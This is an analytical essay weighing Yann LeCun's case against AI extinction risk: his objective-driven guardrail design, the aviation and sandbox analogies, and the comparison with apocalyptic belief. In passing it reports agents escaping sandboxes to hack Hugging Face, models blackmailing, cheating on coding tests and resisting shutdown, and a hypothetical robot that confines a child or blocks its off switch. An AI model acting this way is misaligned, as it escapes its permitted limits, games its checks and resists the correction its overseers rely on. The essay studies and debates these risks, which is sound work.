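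In its strongest form, LeCun's current view is that LLMs can become superb at work that a computer can check but still be unable to plan in a kitchen, which is a narrower claim than he made in 2023. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that current AI was "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He said the idea that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence was "complete BS", although investors had bet hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous".

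Even if he is right about all this, it only postpones the problem, because he still expects machines to match people eventually. At Brown he said that in five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records a more optimistic estimate from him, that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years. That would leave little time for a safety problem that, as he told TIME, engineers "haven't even begun to solve".

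LLMs might also bring human-level AI closer, even if they never reach that level themselves. LeCun described them to TIME as an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. In response to the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, LLMs could help invent whatever replaces them.

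### Turbojets and sandboxes

LeCun's favourite comparison is with aviation. At a Meta event in June 2023, he said that asking people about AI safety was like asking them in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which did not yet exist. The idea would have sounded terrifying, but careful engineering has made turbojets one of the most reliable technologies there is. He told TIME that the doomers' scenario was like building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight and hoping it wouldn't blow up. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

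TIME's editors added a note after this answer, pointing out that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun would not deny this, since he had said in the 2019 debate that early jetliners lost their wings. He thinks mistakes are a normal part of developing any technology.

Engineers learned from those crashes because other people were alive to examine the wreckage and change the next aircraft. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to do either, which weakens the comparison. Trial and error can therefore make AI safe only if the early failures are small, people notice them, and they resemble later, larger failures closely enough for people to learn how to prevent those.

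LeCun said in Seoul that AI will improve gradually in many different fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. His argument about gradual progress is a good answer to anyone who expects a hard takeoff, but a weaker one to Bengio's worry from 2019 that each error does more harm as systems become more powerful. Even gradual progress eventually produces a system whose errors would be too harmful to risk.

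He was also relying on people to be careful. In his MIT slides, he proposed solving the alignment problem, the problem of making a system's goals match what people want, "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. Kahn quoted him as saying that humans "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems without first testing them thoroughly in sandboxes.

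In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked, and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

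LeCun may well be right that a bad sandbox was the cause. But in 2023 he had predicted that engineers would build adequate safeguards, and his 2026 explanation is that they didn't. The company responsible was one of the most experienced in the world, so it is hard to be confident that others will build good sandboxes.

In LeCun's defence, those agents did not have "infinite power", and humanity came to no great harm. One could see the incident as the kind of early crash that engineers learn from. His remark that the agents did what people asked helps his case less, because Russell's coffee robot also does what people ask. Russell was worried about a system that pursues the goal people gave it by means they would have forbidden if they had thought of them, not about one that disobeys.

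Aviation became safe through regulation as well as engineering. Regulators can ground an aircraft, and a new model can't carry passengers until they have certified it. In 2023 LeCun opposed proposals to license the training of very large AI models, which he saw as regulatory capture. Even if that suspicion is justified, it leaves open who will enforce the safety standards he was relying on in Seoul.

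### Objective-driven AI

LeCun has a more specific answer than "engineers will manage". LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketched the design in what he called a position paper. An LLM produces its output directly, one token after another. LeCun's system would instead imagine the results of different plans before it acted:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
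2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts the states that would follow from those actions.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the plan to lower the total, and the system repeats the prediction and the scoring.
6. The system carries out the first action or the first few, looks at the world again and makes a new plan.

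Engineers have used this kind of procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. The new part is that the system would learn the world model and some of the costs from experience. The cost module has two parts. A hard-wired "intrinsic cost" covers things like damage to the robot and, according to Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, any violation of hard-coded limits on behaviour. A trainable "critic" predicts future intrinsic costs. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

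By 2023 LeCun was calling the safety terms "guardrail objectives". He told TIME that with hard-wired guardrails a system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke them. Taken literally, that is a constrained minimisation. The system chooses the actions $a[0], \dots, a[T-1]$ that solve

$$\min_{a[0],\dots,a[T-1]} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}[t]) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_j(\hat{s}[t]) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j \text{ and } t,$$

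where the world model supplies each predicted state from the one before it:

$$\hat{s}[t+1] = \text{Pred}(\hat{s}[t], a[t]).$$

Here the task cost $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far a state is from completing the task, and each guardrail $G_j$ is positive when a state breaks its rule. The system picks the plan with the lowest task cost among those predicted to break no guardrail.

A household robot might have to carry a kitchen knife to the dishwasher while a small child is in the room. The task cost is the time the robot takes. One guardrail requires the knife to stay at least 0.5 metres from any person.

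| Plan | Predicted time | Closest predicted distance to the child | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the kitchen | 20 seconds | 0.3 metres | No |
| Around the table | 30 seconds | 1.2 metres | Yes |
| Wait until the child has left | 90 seconds | 4 metres | Yes |

The robot rejects the quickest plan and goes around the table. It does this without any general wish to be good. An engineer could read the guardrail and see why the robot took that route, which is an advantage over an LLM, where nobody can point to the rule that produced a particular answer.

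The 2022 paper, however, adds the costs together, each with its own weight, instead of setting hard limits, so a large enough saving on the task can outweigh a broken guardrail. Suppose the robot counts one point for each second and *w* points for each metre by which it comes too close. The direct route is 0.2 metres too close and has a total cost of 20 + 0.2*w*, while the route around the table has a cost of 30. If *w* is below 50, the robot takes the direct route and carries the knife too close to the child. LeCun made the intrinsic cost modules immutable, but he let the configurator, another part of the system, adjust their weights for different subgoals. An immutable rule offers little protection if the system can lower its weight. A designer could avoid this by using hard constraints, as in the formula above, so a finished machine need not have this flaw.

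A wrong world model is harder to deal with. The guardrail applies to the predicted state $\hat{s}[t]$, so if the model predicts that the child will stay where she is and she runs after the robot, the plan passes every test and the knife still ends up next to her. The search can make this worse. An actor that compares thousands of plans will tend to favour the ones whose dangers the model has underestimated, because they score better. LeCun's MIT slides listed planning with inaccurate world models, and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain, among the problems still to solve. He suggested that a system could plan for the worst case among several predictions, and it would also keep observing and replanning as it went. Both measures would help the robot in the kitchen, but not much if the model's uncertainty estimates miss the mistake or the first action is already irreversible.

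LeCun's design includes guardrails but leaves open what they should be, and a badly specified one can make the design fail even when every prediction is correct. The robot could satisfy the 0.5-metre rule by shutting the child in the pantry, which keeps the knife away from her and might even let the robot finish sooner. The rule doesn't prohibit locking people up, because the designer didn't think of it. It also doesn't prohibit blocking the owner's way to the off switch, which would make the task more certain to succeed, as in the coffee robot example.

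LeCun thinks writing guardrails is manageable because humanity has long experience of writing laws. Designing guardrails, he told TIME, is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". In the 2019 debate he said engineers have an advantage over lawmakers because they can change a machine's objective directly, while lawmakers can only influence a person's through education and punishment. Russell replied that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten the climate, but they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. LeCun admitted that laws for corporations and governments occasionally fail, and he called that a more immediate existential threat than AI.

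The design also conflicts with one of LeCun's own safeguards. In 2019 he said it would be incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms to a machine's objective, because no one can predict all the consequences of a fixed one. In 2022 he wrote that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Both requirements make sense, but protecting the intrinsic cost from tampering also prevents engineers from correcting it. Perhaps the trainable critic could take in the corrections, or engineers could replace the intrinsic cost between versions. The first option makes safety depend on learning, which the intrinsic cost was supposed to avoid, and the second works only if the machine doesn't prevent the replacement.

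Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, locates the main weakness in the intrinsic cost module. He accepts that the design might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem. LeCun suggests, for example, that a robot could have a built-in dislike of human pain and could find it rewarding when nearby humans feel joy. An engineer would have to write a fixed formula that recognises pain and joy in whatever internal description of the world the machine has learned. The formula would also have to rule out drugs and fake smiles, which could otherwise be the easiest way for the machine to satisfy it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, is sympathetic to LeCun's design and proposes changes that might meet the objections, but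 it also treats the machine's safety as something still to achieve.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) was still promising AI that is "steerable and safe". Researchers can now build small versions of the planning loop. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a system that predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, carries out the first step of the best one and plans again. The basic cost is the average squared difference between the system's representations of the predicted scene and a picture of the goal, each made up of 256 patches of 1,280 numbers. This formula contains no guardrail, and it gives every patch the same weight, so a change in the background counts as much as a change in the object the robot is supposed to move. The experiment is good evidence that planning with a learned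 world model can work, but it does not test whether guardrails would hold in a machine clever enough to look for ways around them.

LeCun's argument about LLMs is the only one that is purely about timing. If he is right, people have longer to prepare. His point about dominance applies to any AI, but it answers a fear of ambitious machines that Russell never expressed. The aviation argument also applies to any AI, but it holds only if progress is slow enough for people to learn from failures. Objective-driven AI would protect people only from systems built that way, and the agents that companies are deploying in 2026 are not. LeCun's strongest assurance is about machines that don't exist yet, and he has said that the ones in use might be dangerous because they can't predict the effects of their actions.

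## Does fear of AI extinction resemble apocalyptic belief?

LeCun's technical arguments don't rule out extinction, so they can't justify the cult label on their own. The label is also a claim about religion, which people can check against what apocalyptic movements have believed and done. Scholars of religion were comparing ideas about AI to apocalyptic belief well before LeCun did, although they were mostly writing about AI optimists.

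### What the words mean

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and a transformation that lets people live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. Their writers resented the limits of the body and looked forward to a virtual world where people who had copied their minds into machines would be smarter and immortal.

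Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, name the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as the main sources of these ideas. In their account, believers divide the universe into mind and body, which correspond to software and hardware. Believers feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to overcome this alienation, with AIs living alongside humans who have uploaded their minds.

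The beliefs Geraci describes are hopeful. Hinton's argument about subgoals offers no hope of a new body, and people who think AI may kill them don't want that to happen. Geraci's work therefore supports LeCun's comparison much less than its title suggests.

Other definitions are broader. Strictly, an apocalypse is a text that reports a divine revelation, though in popular use the word means the end of the world. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology describes apocalypticism as a belief that history follows a determined course, that the present age is close to a crisis, and that good will triumph in a judgment of evil. Millenarianism is the expectation of a long golden age, often after a catastrophe. According to *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia article, the historian Norman Cohn defined it as the expectation of a salvation that is, among other things, collective, earthly and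 imminent. Later scholars also included secular movements. CenSAMM's reference entry *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) mentions groups that expect help from UFOs and describes an "avertive" type, whose members believe that people can prevent the catastrophe by responding properly.

Most scholars of religion say "new religious movement" instead of "cult" because calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has described it. In ordinary use, a cult is a small group that controls its members' lives, usually under a leader whom nobody may question. Such a group need not expect the world to end, and many people who do expect it are churchgoers who belong to no such group. Calling a group an "apocalyptic cult" therefore makes two accusations that need separate evidence.

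### Feature by feature

People who fear extinction think an end could come, many of them within decades, but most don't share the rest of the apocalyptic story. Fauria (2025) reports in *AI apocalypse?* that ancient Jews and Christians found encouragement in the idea of an apocalypse because God was promising a new world. Extinction comes with no such promise, and Hinton doesn't think it is bound to happen. He told Fauria that he wants the public to understand the risks and press politicians to act. This makes him a fairly good match for CenSAMM's avertive type, but that type is broad enough to include anyone who campaigns for flood defences.

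Yudkowsky's position comes closer to the full apocalyptic story. As Ben Landau-Taylor describes it in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a sufficiently intelligent AI exterminates humanity by default, but creates a permanent utopia if researchers completely align its goals with human ones on the first try.

The second feature is an all-powerful agent. Hinton called AI "godlike" when he spoke to Fauria, and a machine that could outwit everyone would have some of a god's power. But believers in a messiah know what he wants and trust him, while people fear a superintelligence because they don't know what it would want. The AI they fear doesn't usually judge anyone either. In one notorious exception, a member of LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky founded, imagined in 2010 a future AI that would torment people who had known it might exist but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky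 banned the topic, saying the post had done psychological damage to some readers. The imagined punishment is very like hell, but it plays no part in Hinton's or Bengio's reasoning.

The idea of an enlightened few also fits some people much better than others. Yudkowsky has devoted readers. Effective altruists often pledge a share of their income and discuss key texts in small groups. Churches have similar habits, but so do political parties and universities. The Zizians, a small network that came out of the community around LessWrong, are closest to what most people mean by a cult. Triple Ampersand (2025), a commentary journal, links them to a series of killings in the United States and describes their doomsday as an AI that subjugates humans as humans have subjugated animals. The Zizians show that a violent group can form around this fear, but they don't represent the hundreds of researchers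 who signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, just as a violent Christian sect doesn't represent Christians in general. Hinton and Bengio try to reach as many people as they can, and nobody has to join a group to hear the argument.

Apocalyptic movements are also known for surviving failed predictions. William Miller, a Baptist preacher, expected Christ to return on 21 March 1844. When nothing happened, his followers moved the date to 22 October. Landau-Taylor argues that careful AI forecasters avoid this embarrassment by never quite committing to a date. *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario, drew criticism for its title and then added a note saying that 2027 was only its writers' most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians, the years by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky refuses to give dates.

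Landau-Taylor has a point about Yudkowsky, because a forecaster who gives no date can't miss it. Landau-Taylor's criticism of *AI 2027* is less fair. Honest forecasters often have to give a range of dates, and the *AI 2027* forecast will look steadily worse if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s.

Chollet worried that people were withdrawing from ordinary life, having heard from some who had stopped saving for retirement. Landau-Taylor adds that some people who believe in a coming apocalypse decide not to have children. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, have taken part in Senate briefings and public campaigns. However, withdrawal isn't a reliable mark of a millenarian group. CenSAMM notes that such groups' relations with the society around them range from violent confrontation to deliberate conciliation.

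### Two hundred failed prophecies

Even a loose resemblance would matter if apocalyptic forecasts always failed. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose that every prophecy has the same unknown probability *p* of coming true, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the probability that the next prophecy succeeds is

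$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

With 200 failures this is 1 in 202, or about 0.5 percent.

A 1 in 202 chance, or about 0.5 percent, is already too high to ignore. A 0.5 percent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 40 million, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. The figure is also only a starting point, which people should adjust using whatever else they know. Getting from 1 in 202 to 10 percent, the lower end of Hinton's estimate, takes evidence that is about 22 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, which a good medical test can provide for a diagnosis.

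If anything, Laplace's rule gives prophecies too high a chance of coming true. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives an event a 50 percent chance at the first trial, before anyone has any evidence. The rule also implies an even chance that at least one of the next 201 prophecies will come true, which hardly anyone believes. A similar formula that starts from 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 1,200 after 200 failures, so the result depends much more on the starting figure than on the failures.

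The 200 failed predictions also aren't independent of one another. The Puritan minister Cotton Mather made three of them, because he revised his date twice. Many of the other predictors calculated their dates from scripture. Their failures are strong evidence against that method, but nobody discussed here uses scripture to predict what AI will do.

Landau-Taylor compares fear of AI extinction with earlier popular fears that technology would destroy civilisation, which is a better comparison than the one with prophets. He dates these fears from the end of the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War brought the bombers and then the nuclear bomb, and it killed around 7 percent of Europe's population, but civilisation survived. After that people feared radioactive fallout,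 nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

In Landau-Taylor's account, each of these fears began with intellectuals who described, usually correctly, something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then went from saying it was possible in principle to saying it would happen soon, using models full of weak assumptions. Journalists and activists dropped the caveats. The public lost interest when the apocalypse hadn't arrived after 20 or 30 years. This is the best version of the argument from failed prophecies, because it identifies a particular mistake that people worried about AI could also be making, which is to treat a sound argument that superintelligence would be dangerous as evidence that someone is about to build it.

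But if Baldwin's fear and the six that followed count as seven failures, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 9 chance of coming true, or 11 percent. That is much less comforting, and it falls within Hinton's range. Some of the seven also failed because people listened, and a warning that works looks like a false prophecy afterwards. Landau-Taylor himself recounts how wealthy countries made industry clean up its pollution in the 1970s and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

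*A toy model for technological existential risk* counts technologies instead of warnings. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of humanity drawing balls blindly from an urn. White balls are fairly harmless inventions, and a black ball is an invention that kills everyone. So far nobody has drawn a black one. Nobody knows how many inventions there have been, so the 1,000 in the last row of this table is an assumption.

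| What counts as one trial | Failures so far | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Public prophecies of the end | 200 | 0.5% |
| Popular fears of technological doom | 7 | 11% |
| New technologies | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks because people keep inventing things. By the same rule, there is a 9 percent chance that at least one of the next 100 technologies is black.

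Freitas Groff (2023) made a more systematic attempt in *AI Reference Classes*. His starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparison classes he used and how he combined them. Most classes did not support a probability of doom above 50%. The failed-prophecy argument can therefore count against Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it can't show that Hinton's estimate is absurd. Choosing the right class requires a judgment about what AI is like, and the two sides disagree about that.

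### Nobody survives to record a success

Another problem with counting failed forecasts of human extinction is that if one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this point against Ryan Briggs, who had argued that people have often predicted the world's end at the hands of superior beings and have always been wrong. Survivors will find only failed forecasts of extinction, however dangerous their world has been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this effect "anthropic shadow" and think it leads people to underestimate risks such as asteroids.

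A reader objected with a thought experiment in which someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, will probably paint a blue tile red. People who find a blue tile will on average have had fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. They can still best estimate the bias by counting the heads, because the tile's colour depends only on the flips and adds no information. Likewise, the reader argued, our existence adds nothing once we know how many catastrophes there have been. The reply was that people can see a red tile, but nobody can observe their own extinction. The two did not reach agreement, and philosophers still dispute whether people should treat their own existence as evidence.

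The dispute hardly matters for most of the 200 prophecies, because the survivorship problem affects only forecasts in which everyone dies. Christ's return would have left plenty of witnesses, so Miller's prediction really did fail. If the comparison is limited to forecasts of human extinction, the record is very short, and it would be hard to conclude much from it.

### What a resemblance can show

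Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk arguing that worry about superintelligence looks like religion. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* concedes that most millenarians have been wrong and behaved self-destructively. But many people have also wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and medicine can do it. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, accepts that suspicion of a cranky-looking idea is reasonable, but only until one has heard the arguments for it. MIRI is defending itself here, but its reasoning is sound.

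Thelot's essay goes wrong by skipping that step. Thelot identifies six stages in millenarian stories: a bad present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot fits talk about AI to all six and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. But one of the essay's own examples of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An astronomer who had found an asteroid heading for Earth would fit the pattern too, and policymakers would be foolish to ignore her. The AI version also combines different people's beliefs, with most of the prophecy and the utopia coming from optimists and the threat from pessimists.

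A resemblance to apocalyptic belief is better evidence of how a belief spreads than of whether it is true. Landau-Taylor argues that stories in which technology destroys the world have a large audience. If so, such a story will find followers whether or not it is true. The audience may also affect which version people hear. A single evil machine that takes over in an afternoon is easier to remember than a gradual loss of control across a whole economy, even if the second is more likely.

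Briggs has stood by his comparison, calling the match with messianic prophecy "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". But he has also found merit in another explanation, that the risk may be real but so strange that people describe it using stories they already know. If so, the religious tone would come from the people describing the danger, and the size of the danger would remain an open question.

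### Could anything prove it wrong?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a more precise accusation against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer because their company, Mechanize, builds AI. They begin by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world.

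They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explain themselves in parables, and make no predictions that anyone could check on today's systems. This criticism goes beyond calling the method wrong, since flat-earthers are also wrong but start from something observed.

The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers evidence that AIs have "alien" drives. It lists models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these vices are all recognisably human and rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also discount friendly behaviour because companies trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker who brings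 homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone.

The cookie example is a good one, but it overlooks that the co-worker, unlike an AI, hasn't been repeatedly trained to look generous. Interviewers rightly infer little from a candidate's good manners for a similar reason. Still, people who discount friendly behaviour ought to say what behaviour would reassure them, or their critics are right to complain.

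When the essay appeared on a forum for effective altruists, one reader argued that some dangerous behaviour can't appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers produce it in the laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another thought the argument about alien drives was irrelevant, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough.

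Barnett and colleagues also say that daily experience counts against the book, because millions of people use AI and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. But if experience can count against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. Perhaps they mean that the natural reading of the theory has failed and that its defenders have retreated to one that nothing could refute. They also challenge the book's main analogy, between natural selection and AI training. They point out that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. Training would then be more like bringing up a child, and its results would be easier to predict. This objection could well be right, and people can test it on real networks.

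Parts of the case for extinction risk can also be tested. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, as instrumental convergence would predict. If a long series of increasingly capable agents had never resisted, that would have been good evidence against instrumental convergence. But people could refute the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone only by building one and surviving. LeCun's assurance that engineers will keep such a machine under control has the same defect, because no one can test it decisively until the machine exists.

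The probabilities people quote are no easier to check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists estimates from Yudkowsky (roughly 95 to 100 percent), Hinton, and the investor Marc Andreessen (0 percent). It calls Andreessen's figure a logical impossibility, because nobody can rule out something that has never happened under untested conditions. Yudkowsky's figure is nearly as hard to justify, for much the same reason.

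### The reversed charge

Some critics think the real cult is the belief that AI will transcend humanity. Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, eventually answered "yes" when Fauria asked whether AI was his religion. He fits almost every part of Geraci's definition. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped organise the 2023 letter calling for a pause, called the race to build superintelligence a "pseudoreligious pursuit". He also compared the heads of the four big American AI companies to prophets, each saying that the technology is so dangerous that he alone must build it. Jäger and ElleJay make a political criticism in *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology*, arguing that a "salvation myth" promotes a society in which a select few reap all the benefits.

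Dylan Baker, a former Google employee who studies AI's present harms, believes frightening problems tempt people in the industry into fantastical thinking, much as fear of the future draws others into cults. The difference, Baker said, is that the industry has "billions of dollars to actually enact their ideas". Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a millenarian project because its goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. That description fits less well now that AI keeps reaching milestones earlier than forecasters expected.

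The reversed charge has better support than LeCun's because its targets do promise immortality and a new world, and at least one accepts the label. Geraci also told Fauria that people now have a financial incentive to say human-level AI is imminent. But a person can hope for eternal life and still be right about how capable machines will become. CenSAMM notes that liberal political discourse has used the language of millenarianism to discredit rivals on the left and right as fanatics. In the AI debate, people who fear the technology and people who dismiss that fear now both use this language against their opponents.

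### Does the talk itself do harm?

LeCun and Chollet were also worried about people who are frightened of AI extinction. The PauseAI chat posts about grief and lost sleep are good evidence that some people are suffering. The posts can't show how many, because the most frightened people are the most likely to join such a group and write about their fear.

In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that "a small proportion of high school students" were "kind of depressed" because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He gave no figures, and his remark combines two fears that may have very different effects. His comment that October about people with "mental issues" inside AI labs was hearsay, as he indicated by saying "apparently". Neither remark shows whether the warnings made people ill or whether people who were already anxious went looking for an explanation. Researchers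 would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

Even if the warnings do make some teenagers depressed, it still matters whether the warnings are accurate. Doctors are right to tell patients they have cancer, even though the news frightens them, but a good doctor doesn't call death certain when the patient will probably live. By that standard, LeCun's complaint is fair against people who tell teenagers that extinction is all but inevitable, but much weaker against Hinton, who thinks survival is more likely than extinction.

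## How did Hinton and Bengio answer?

Hinton and Bengio answered LeCun's arguments publicly, often naming him. Bengio debated LeCun on stage in Toronto on 22 June 2023, about three weeks after signing the *Statement on AI Risk* with Hinton.

### The Munk Debate

At the Munk Debate, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

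Karl von Wendt summarised the four debaters' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), admitting that he was heavily biased towards Tegmark and Bengio. Tegmark put the existential risk from AI above 10 percent. Bengio said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind, and that he now thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away. LeCun agreed that such machines were possible, but said that developers would make them docile and would not build unsafe ones, and that good people would have better AI than bad people. He thought the risk was about the same as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell did not expect superhuman AI in the foreseeable future, and called the fear ungrounded speculation that drew attention away from present harms.

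LeCun and Mitchell therefore opposed the motion for incompatible reasons. LeCun thought machines would outsmart people, which contradicted Mitchell on the main issue. If she was right about how slowly AI would progress, nobody needed his safeguards yet. Von Wendt speculated that the disagreement helped LeCun by making him look like the moderate on stage.

Mitchell also said that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people really want. One of von Wendt's readers regretted that nobody gave the obvious reply that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. Bengio did give that reply in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

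Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers took votes by email. Support was 61 percent in an early count, but their final tally was 64 percent for and 36 percent against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point change and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners.

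A change this small is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone, since the people who answered an email may not have been typical of those who voted in the hall. The motion was also vague. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone could reasonably call that a threat or vote no because it probably won't happen. *Munk AI debate*, written by a supporter of the motion, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other.

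Von Wendt had given 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio corrected him, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop where most of the researchers knew little or nothing about AI safety.

### "Lying is a big word"

The quarrel resumed that autumn, shortly before the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. On 25 October, Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2023), that he had sought out people who worried about extinction and asked how they thought it could happen. Some described a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon, and others described an AI inadvertently driving humans to extinction. Ng was not convinced, and he feared that sensational claims about extinction would do serious harm.

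Four days later Tegmark challenged LeCun on X to offer "arguments rather than acronyms". In the post, which DailyAI reproduced, he said nobody could refute the case made by Hinton, Bengio and others with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied with the post accusing Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of fear-mongering.

Ng then told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to ...", and that lobbyists then used this fear as a weapon. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him calling proposals to license AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea". Press reports, including Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), summed this up as Ng accusing the companies of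 lying. They quote no full sentence in which he uses that word, although he comes close to it by saying the companies created fear for commercial reasons.

Hinton replied on 31 October that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy. He wrote that his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely was one "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory".

Hinton's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear began as a sales tactic, because he was still issuing the warning after giving up a senior job at Google, which would have gained from the supposed plot. But it doesn't refute Ng's claim, which was about the companies' motives. A company can use a sincere scientist's warning, and it would have good reason to prefer a sincere scientist to a paid one. To test Ng's claim, someone would have to look at what the companies asked legislators for.

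LeCun took roughly this line when he replied to Hinton. He wrote that "You and Yoshua are inadvertently helping" those who want to keep AI research "under lock and key", in a post quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). By saying "inadvertently", LeCun accepted that his two friends were honest, but he treated their warning mainly as help for his commercial rivals. He didn't address in the post whether the warning was correct.

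He was less clear about whether the companies were lying. VentureBeat quotes him as writing that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implies that others were. But he added that "lying is a big word that I haven't used". He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and that they exaggerated the danger and had an "unwarranted superiority complex". He had already allowed in 2023 that some of them might be sincere, so calling Amodei deluded three years later was less of a reversal than it seems.

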